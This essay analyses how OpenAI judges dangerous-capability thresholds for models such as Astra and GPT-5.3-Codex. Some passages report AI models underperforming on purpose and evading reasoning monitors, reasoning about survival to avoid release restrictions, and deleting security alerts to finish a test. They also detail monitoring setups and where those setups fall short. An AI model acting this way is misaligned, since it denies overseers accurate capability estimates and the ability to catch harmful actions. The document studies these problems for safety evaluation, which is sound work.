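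Twelve other scientists took the same test. OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4 per cent, as the indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.4 per cent.

OpenAI uses a different kind of test for Critical. In one such test, a model receives 5,000 variants of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with measurements of how well each one packages its contents, and must predict the results for 1,100 more. The score measures how closely the model's ranking matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. A simple method based on a freely available biology model scored 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600.

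For cybersecurity, OpenAI used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The test has 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker wants. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and full marks if any of them reaches the last checkpoint. Astra scored 100 per cent.

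The main test for AI self-improvement has 41 research bugs, of which Astra solved the equivalent of 32. OpenAI doesn't publish the indicative threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra fell short by one bug or several.

Another self-improvement test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the percentage cut in training time, so going from 100 minutes to 40 scores 60 per cent. The best human solution scores 72.4 per cent. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compared it with, but OpenAI warned that the test was too small to show whether Astra could design and carry out a frontier training run.

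| Test | Threshold tested | Comparison | Indicative threshold | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | Biology, High | 36 virologists averaged 22.1% | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Laboratory protocols | Biology, High | 19 scientists; 80th percentile 54% | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge | Biology, High | Experts' most common answers scored 80% | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
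| TroubleshootingBench | Biology, High | 12 scientists; 80th percentile 36.4% | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Virus shell prediction | Biology, Critical | Simple method scored 0.288 | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | No human score published | Not published | 100% |
| Research debugging | Self-improvement, High | Researchers took hours to days per bug | Not published | 78.0% |

The scores in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer. This matters most for the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about things people normally learn only by doing the work. Astra answered 38 correctly, and OpenAI added 16 refusals or partial refusals to reach 54. Astra would have reached the threshold of 48 if it knew at least 10 of those 16 answers, while guessing on all 16 would have given it about four.

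Counting all 16 as correct is cautious, but testing a version of the model without refusals would have given a more precise answer. The 2025 framework also requires testing such a version, and OpenAI did so for the Critical threshold.

The thresholds are partly conventions. A model might help a beginner a great deal without matching the best fifth of scientists. For three tests for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI chose preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It said they were difficult to set and that it expected to change them.

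The cybersecurity rating also depended on slower work by experts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* cited both internal evaluations and expert assessments as reasons the company could not rule out Critical. In one expert-led assessment described in the system card, Astra had to break into a widely used browser. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas.

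Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. An automated test might have recorded the first attack as a full success without revealing the missing protections.

### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

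OpenAI says it wants tests with high "recall" and high "precision". Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A test with high recall can still have low precision if dangerous models are rare.

Suppose OpenAI makes 100 releases, and five of them truly cross a threshold. A test catches 90 per cent of these five, but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 95. On average, the results would be:

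| | Truly crosses the threshold | Does not cross it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test raises an alarm | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Test raises no alarm | 0.5 | 85.5 | 86 |

Only 4.5 of the 14 alarms, about 32 per cent, are correct. If OpenAI relied on the test alone, it would apply strict safeguards to more than twice as many harmless models as dangerous ones. A deep dive into each of the 14 flagged models could remove most of the false alarms.

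But deep dives make mistakes too. Suppose they are also right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the test. The deep dives would reduce the false alarms from 9.5 to 0.95, but would also wrongly clear 0.45 of the dangerous models. Including the 0.5 that the test missed, the total number of dangerous models missed would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. OpenAI could avoid this by continuing to treat a flagged model as dangerous unless the deep dive gave very strong evidence that it was safe.

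Deep dives into flagged models can't find dangerous models that the tests failed to flag. Checking a random sample of the 86 unflagged models wouldn't help much, since only about one in 170 such models would be dangerous. OpenAI could do better by investigating models that scored just below an indicative threshold, or by lowering the threshold. If a lower threshold caught 98 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the others, the number missed would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but the number needing a deep dive would rise from 14 to about 33.

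These error rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. To measure them, OpenAI would need to know which of its models could help cause a catastrophe.

Running several tests helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold in biology all use written questions. If a model can answer such questions without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory, all four could overstate its capability for the same reason.

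### From written questions to the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

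The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. These tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

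Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. The trial therefore found no evidence that the models helped beginners complete the whole sequence.

The trial also couldn't rule out a large effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The results are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from about a quarter to 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

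Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. The AI group also got further through the individual steps of most tasks. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

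The conversations with the models may explain why good test scores didn't lead to more success. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Beginners often couldn't spot these mistakes, though an expert might have. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

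The trial fits OpenAI's definition of High fairly well, because the participants were beginners and the internet group had much the same tools as in OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The result is consistent with OpenAI's decision to place o3, one of the models in the trial, below High. But participants got access to GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, only about two weeks before the trial ended, so the trial doesn't show whether OpenAI was right about that model. It is even weaker evidence about Astra, which came out a year later.

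The study could also overestimate or underestimate the danger from a real attacker. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, while an attacker would have to find the equipment and put the steps together. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and be better at using AI than the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

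### Tests that stop being useful

A test is "saturated" when models do so well on it that further improvement hardly shows. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used for the High threshold in cybersecurity because they were saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached the level it measures, but not how far the model has gone beyond it, so it is little use for judging how close a High model is to Critical.

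A test can also stop being useful before models score 100 per cent. OpenAI found that one of its older self-improvement tests included problems that could not be solved under the test conditions, so even a perfect model would have lost marks.

OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for High in biology, TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test, may be saturated, and it is considering retiring them. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on both. It scored above the threshold on one of the other two tests and below it on the other, so retiring the saturated tests would make the automated evidence much less clear.

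Some high scores are misleading because the answers, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. This is called contamination. In one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't make an attack from the flaw it was given, so it used a different, publicly known flaw from its training data. OpenAI acknowledged that contamination might have inflated Astra's perfect score.

To check, OpenAI made a new version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 100 and 78.5 per cent on the original. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, since the new flaws could be harder and the two versions may use different scoring. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the new test, so its lower score doesn't mean it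 was harmless.

A test can also accidentally reveal part of the answer. In one biology test, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. OpenAI found that the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true", and that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from it that only one protein was correct. A model guessing at random on each protein would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time, but knowing that only one was correct could raise that to 20 per cent. Astra, the final model, scored zero, so the clue evidently didn't help it, but OpenAI retired the test.

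### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its tests of Astra's alignment, because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters less in a capability test if the model still performs as well as it can. But a model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging.

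OpenAI studied whether it would notice a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It gave Astra 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and told it to underperform. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A second AI model then checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor detected sandbagging on fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

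A fall of about 16 points would have pushed Astra's unadjusted score on TroubleshootingBench from 48 to about 33 per cent, below the indicative threshold. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by Astra.

However, Astra didn't try to hide what it was doing when OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned that its reasoning was being monitored, but didn't ask it to avoid detection.

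In a less reassuring experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system. At first, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all. The experiment shows that knowing about a monitor can change how the model behaves, but it isn't evidence of sandbagging, because Astra was following an instruction to attack.

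OpenAI's planned responses to sandbagging help only if OpenAI suspects a problem. Training a model on the task might reveal a hidden ability, but the 2025 framework no longer requires such training for most models.

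## How does OpenAI decide when the evidence is inconclusive?

OpenAI has usually been cautious. When it could not rule out that a model had reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, it treated the model as High and applied the safeguards. But the 2025 framework doesn't require this caution. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI has classified its models below High even while reporting that they speed up its research.

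### The rules for doubtful cases

After the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds that the model has crossed a threshold, finds that it hasn't, or asks for a deep dive. Test scores inform the finding, but OpenAI says it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests are.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the SAG may conclude that a model is below High when some of its scores are above their indicative thresholds. The SAG probably can, since the scores alone don't determine its conclusion.

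OpenAI also doesn't say how sure the SAG must be, or what it should do when tests give conflicting results. Nor does it say whether a model should be treated as High or below High until the evidence shows otherwise. If the SAG's members can't agree, the chair decides.

OpenAI doesn't say how certain it must be to classify a model as High, although it gives loose standards for other decisions in the framework. A release needs testing if the model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. Work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. The SAG must be "confident" that the safeguards are good enough before it recommends releasing a High model.

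### Waiting for proof or acting on doubt

OpenAI could treat a model as High only once the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or whenever OpenAI can't rule this out. The second approach is called a precautionary designation.

If OpenAI waits for proof that a model is dangerous, it risks releasing the model without the safeguards it needs, but if it acts without proof, it risks putting strict safeguards on a harmless one. The harmless model might then refuse a vaccine researcher's requests, a security engineer might have to prove their identity, and OpenAI would pay for unnecessary monitoring.

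The better choice depends on how costly each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. On average, treating it as High is better when

*p* × (cost of missing a dangerous model) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, OpenAI should treat a model as High when there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it has crossed the High threshold. Waiting for 95 per cent certainty would make sense only if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as missing a dangerous model, which is hard to defend when the danger is thousands of deaths.

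If any doubt were enough to classify a model as High, even a very weak model would qualify, because no test can reduce the probability of High capability to zero. Even with a precautionary approach, OpenAI therefore needs a standard for how much evidence is enough to rule out the danger.

### ChatGPT agent and later models in biology

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed, and biosecurity experts thought novices would still need laboratory skills.

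Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged the lack of definitive evidence when she explained the decision to Fortune (2025). Someone else at OpenAI also defended the decision, saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. NTI also praised the decision and called this kind of precaution essential for reducing the risks of new technologies.

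Three months earlier, the SAG had placed o3 below High, even though OpenAI had warned that its models were close to helping novices. The difference may have been justified, since ChatGPT agent could do more on a computer by itself. But OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how likely either model was to have crossed the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from a more capable model and how much from a more cautious SAG.

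OpenAI has kept the precautionary designation for its main models since then. In August 2025 it used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning version. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in biology because it had done so for the rest of the GPT-5 series. The model scored below the median scientist's 42 per cent on correcting laboratory protocols but beat the virologists' baseline on another test.

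By September 2026 it was still unclear whether Astra met the High threshold in biology. OpenAI said it was treating the model as High as a precaution, and that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The framework calls for a deep dive when there is doubt, but even a large one might not settle this case. The 153-person laboratory trial of beginners did not rule out a large benefit from AI, and it mostly tested models a year older than Astra.

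A precaution that lasts for years hinders biologists whose legitimate questions the models refuse. But lifting it after one reassuring result would be risky, because the models keep improving during the studies.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a rule for cybersecurity

OpenAI has explained its reasoning most fully for cybersecurity. In late 2025 it placed the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below the High threshold but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

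OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company reached that decision. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set a score for each test, which it called a "canary threshold".

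| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional hacking puzzles | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| Consistency | Attacks on 34 web applications with real flaws | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks | 15 scenarios in simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI said passing them was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests were easier than real attacks in several ways. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice the intruder and respond.

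In effect, OpenAI rules out High for a model that fails any of the three tests, and treats a model that passes all three as High because it might be. But OpenAI put this rule in a system card, not in the framework, so it could use a different one for the next model without revising its policy.

The rule is also narrower than the framework's definition, under which a model is High if it can automate either complete attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Under the rule, a model that was excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but too inconsistent would be below High. OpenAI justifies this by saying that both kinds of attack have required all three skills in the past.

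That may not hold for attacks that use AI. An attacker who can run a model cheaply might not care if it fails nine times out of ten, as long as the failures don't give the attack away. OpenAI has a partial answer, because repeated failures could alert the defenders. But an attacker could look for flaws in a private copy of the software, where defenders wouldn't see the failures.

The result on consistency was also close. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on this skill, but its score was only three percentage points lower. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so if it did the same for both models, the gap was about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily explain. The improvement on complete attacks is more convincing because the number of successful scenarios rose from 8 to 12, although a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario.

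OpenAI's testers also learned things that the scores don't show. In one scenario, the model had to get through a network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but then found a key left in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this mistake in the scenario, the model failed, so the official result is a fail. The earlier attempt is still informative, because real networks contain similar mistakes.

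Some of the outside evidence was less worrying. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of the challenges in its test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The model succeeded 72 per cent of the time at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI published these results but didn't say how much weight it gave them. If OpenAI had been waiting for proof, these results would have been a good reason to keep the model below High.

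The public did not always hear how uncertain the finding was. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, which suggested that OpenAI had established the rating. The company's blog post on the same release said there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

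OpenAI also acted on inconclusive evidence at the higher threshold. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and several weeks later it concluded that the model was Critical.

### The research intern and the research engineer

AI self-improvement is harder to judge because the High threshold depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own staff. The model must help as much as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer would, and tests of a model working alone can't measure that directly.

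On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was below High. Three days later, it announced that it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Both statements could be true. An intern who needs clear instructions is less useful than an experienced engineer. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a very small part of the agents' work.

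However, the threshold depends on the total amount of help, and several interns might be as useful as one good engineer. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If an agent accomplished about a third as much per hour as a mid-career engineer, the agents would together do roughly one engineer's work per researcher. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much an agent accomplishes per hour. The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

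An average could also mislead, because the threshold refers to "every" researcher and some use agents far more than others. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.

OpenAI reported other signs that the agents were useful. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI said the evidence overall matched a widespread impression among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

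But it also warned against reading too much into the figures. OpenAI had more computing power than before, which could explain some of the extra experiments. And even if agents speed up coding, other things may still limit the pace of research, such as computing power or the tasks that are hardest to automate.

OpenAI didn't cite any of these usage figures in its assessment of Astra. It relied on five tests:

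- finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments;
- speeding up the training of a small language model;
- writing fast, low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- improving an existing model through further training, with one graphics processor and five hours to do it;
- solving 72 problems based on machine-learning competitions.

In its written explanation, OpenAI mentions an indicative threshold only for the first test, where Astra fell short. Readers therefore can't tell what results on the other four would have suggested High, or what OpenAI would have done if Astra had passed the bug test and done poorly on the rest.

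### How firmly had OpenAI ruled out High?

OpenAI's earlier finding for GPT-5.3-Codex looks less secure in hindsight. In that model's system card, the company said the results of two tests let it "rule out" High capability in self-improvement. The model had to make changes to a large internal codebase in one test and, in the other, explain 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

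By September OpenAI had replaced both tests, the first because it was becoming saturated and the second because some of its problems were unsolvable. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have been below the High threshold, but these tests were weak evidence for that.

OpenAI also described the threshold differently in that system card, as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". This sounds like a model that can do the engineer's job. Under the framework, the model only has to be as helpful as such an assistant would be, which it could be by doing part of the job very quickly for everyone.

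The same document includes a further reason for doubt. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would encourage this. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

Apollo did not report the same behaviour on OpenAI's self-improvement tests, but its finding makes it harder to rule out High based on low scores. OpenAI doesn't say whether it considered its planned remedies for sandbagging for these tests, such as assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

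### Should Astra have been High as a precaution?

There is a good case for the designation, because a false alarm would have added very little burden. The designation would have required only security controls, which Astra already needed because it was High in biology. Even a fairly small chance that Astra had crossed the threshold could have justified the designation.

The main argument against the High designation is that it would have brought little immediate protection. If OpenAI announced High too early, people might take the next warning less seriously. Astra had also failed to reach a threshold set in advance, and GPT-5.2-Codex had stayed below High in cybersecurity for a similar reason.

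But a public finding of High would have been a useful warning, because it would have given outsiders a reason to ask whether OpenAI had made enough progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

OpenAI did warn the public in other ways. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the same time that faster AI progress was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). These warnings gave the public useful information but created no obligations under the framework. In OpenAI's later internal survey, the researchers preferred the newest model, which makes the question more pressing for Astra's successors.

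### The case for and against discretion

The best argument for leaving these decisions to the SAG is that tests become outdated faster than OpenAI revises its policy. A rule that only counted passes would give possibly saturated biology tests the same weight as better ones. It would also ignore evidence such as the deleted alerts, which count as a failure in the official results.

OpenAI has also used its discretion to add protections. It applied the safeguards for High to ChatGPT agent despite mixed results, and to GPT-5.3-Codex despite Irregular's results.

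However, OpenAI had safeguards ready when it made both decisions. It had been warning about biology since February 2025, and it said its cybersecurity safeguards came from an "intensive, months-long" effort. It treated the models as High and still released them, with restrictions. The decision would be harder if a model might be High, its safeguards were months away, and a competitor had just released something similar. The framework would then allow the SAG to require proof before calling the model High.

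The SAG's discretion also depends on OpenAI testing for a capability, because without tests there are no results to be cautious about. The online commentary *ChatGPT Agent* complained in 2025 that it was unclear which capabilities would trigger safeguards against misalignment. Autonomy seemed the most relevant, but OpenAI did not appear to measure it.

OpenAI could make the SAG's judgement easier to check without replacing it with a formula. For each close decision, it could publish the SAG's estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, along with the probability at which OpenAI would require safeguards. An estimate such as 20 per cent would be imprecise, but outsiders could compare it with the estimate for the next model and, if only one of the two received safeguards, ask why. OpenAI could also say what evidence would change its decision, as it has begun to do in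 biology by naming laboratory studies.

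## What happened when a model reached Critical?

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and paused some of its work on Astra, but it did not halt all development of the model. It announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and began releasing it two days later. It had expected to update the framework first but did not. Whether OpenAI broke its rule on halting development is less clear, because the wording is ambiguous about when a halt must start and what ends it.

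### What OpenAI said in advance

Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI predicted that it would update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI still lacked a Critical standard, and an update to the framework would have been the natural place to set one. If OpenAI had done so in time, it would have known what protection its first Critical model needed and might not have had to halt development.

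The framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated Critical if the safeguards are good enough both during development and after release. They are needed during development because a disloyal employee or the model itself could cause harm before release.

### From doubt to a Critical rating

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests. The next day, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a Critical rating.

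OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, gives more detail about which work had stopped. Together with the company's September announcements, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | Work on Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | OpenAI paused activities that did not yet meet its new security controls |
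| 18 August | Astra might be Critical, and the framework would "evolve" | Some training and testing continued; many other workloads, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run, were on hold |
| 28 August | New requirements for the largest run were in place | OpenAI restarted that run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release | Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold |
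| 3 September | The release could begin | Customers began to get Astra, with restricted cyber functions |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training because of the break-in, which makes it harder to tell which pauses were due to Astra's abilities.

The evidence for the Critical rating included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its attack on a widely used browser. OpenAI reported that in another expert-led test, Astra found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

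OpenAI did not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met. Its summary, that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", matches the condition about zero-day exploits. The examples in the announcement come from browser software and one operating system. These may count as "many" systems, since many kinds of critical systems run on the same software, but OpenAI did not explain how it had decided that they did.

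### The safeguards OpenAI named

OpenAI identified two routes to serious harm. A customer could use Astra for an attack, or Astra could take harmful actions that nobody had requested.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI says in the system card that it built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models. Separate classifiers check for dangerous requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

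Most customers can't use Astra's full hacking ability. The standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as demonstrating that an exploit works, according to eWeek. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for these tasks, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

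During development, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, isolated the systems it ran on and restricted its network access. It also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents, and limited that use at first.

From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more capable AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

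OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something suspicious. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. The two steps could take an hour, which is a long time when the model can attack computer systems without help. By November OpenAI could stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Staff may still need time to decide whether to give that order.

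### How strong was the evidence for the safeguards?

OpenAI's own tests of Astra's behaviour were encouraging. In one, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to put more emphasis on the limits of such results, writing that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would behave reliably in other settings. The revision also clarified how the test related to Astra's training. That relationship matters because a model could learn to avoid one kind of temptation without becoming more trustworthy in general.

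OpenAI also had less reason to trust its monitors. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested some of the abilities that could help a model escape monitoring. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss what the model doesn't write down or deliberately disguises. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of maths competition problems that take a person around 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached that rate only on problems that take a person under four minutes. When the institute gave the models a rule about how to write their reasoning, Astra followed it 93 per cent of the time and Sol 48 per cent.

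The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It had limited time and couldn't complete tests in which Astra worked as an agent. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would make the 31-minute figure too high.

OpenAI found some reassurance in another test, where Astra had to secretly solve difficult maths problems while doing a programming task. Astra could solve some of the problems, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. This suggests Astra would struggle to hide long, complicated planning, even if it can hide simpler misbehaviour.

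More independent evidence may come from four outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. These assessments began too late to influence the decision to release Astra.

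### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had rated the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as High.

OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity, CNA reported. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI told Linux's maintainers about 304 critical findings and proposed fixes.

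These numbers show how much damage the model could do and how useful it could be to defenders, but they don't by themselves show that it met the Critical threshold for zero-day exploits, which requires a model to work without human intervention. OpenAI said the model "helped" develop the Linux exploits, and the numbers don't separate its work from the researchers'.

GPT-6 Cyber needed different safeguards from Astra's. OpenAI can train a general model to refuse hacking requests, but refusing them would defeat the purpose of a model for security testers. OpenAI therefore had to rely more on choosing its customers. It first gave the model to a few customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for advanced, authorised security work, and planned to give it to all approved customers of the programme within weeks.

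OpenAI's 2025 framework lists trust-based access among its safeguards, so this approach is consistent with it. However, its effectiveness depends on the vetting, and someone could steal a customer's account after the customer has passed the checks.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI paused only part of Astra's development. On 18 August it said that some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements, while a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold. Some press reports left this unclear. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, reported that Astra workloads "remain paused" without mentioning those that had continued.

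OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning is not good evidence of a halt under the Critical rule either. On 18 August the company presented the pause as part of its response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the concerns about Astra. On 1 September it said the pause came after the break-in and covered "certain" training, some of it for Astra. Neither post gives start or end dates for the pause.

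OpenAI could argue that no halt was due in August. The rule applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until September. By then it believed it had suitable safeguards, so any halt would have ended immediately. The August and September posts do not include this argument, but it fits the rule's wording fairly closely.

The argument is less convincing given that OpenAI had earlier rated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex High because it couldn't rule out that they had reached that threshold. It had the same kind of doubt about Astra at a more serious threshold, but waited 25 days before rating it Critical. OpenAI added protections during that time, and Astra may have become more capable between the two announcements, but OpenAI also kept developing a model it thought might already be Critical.

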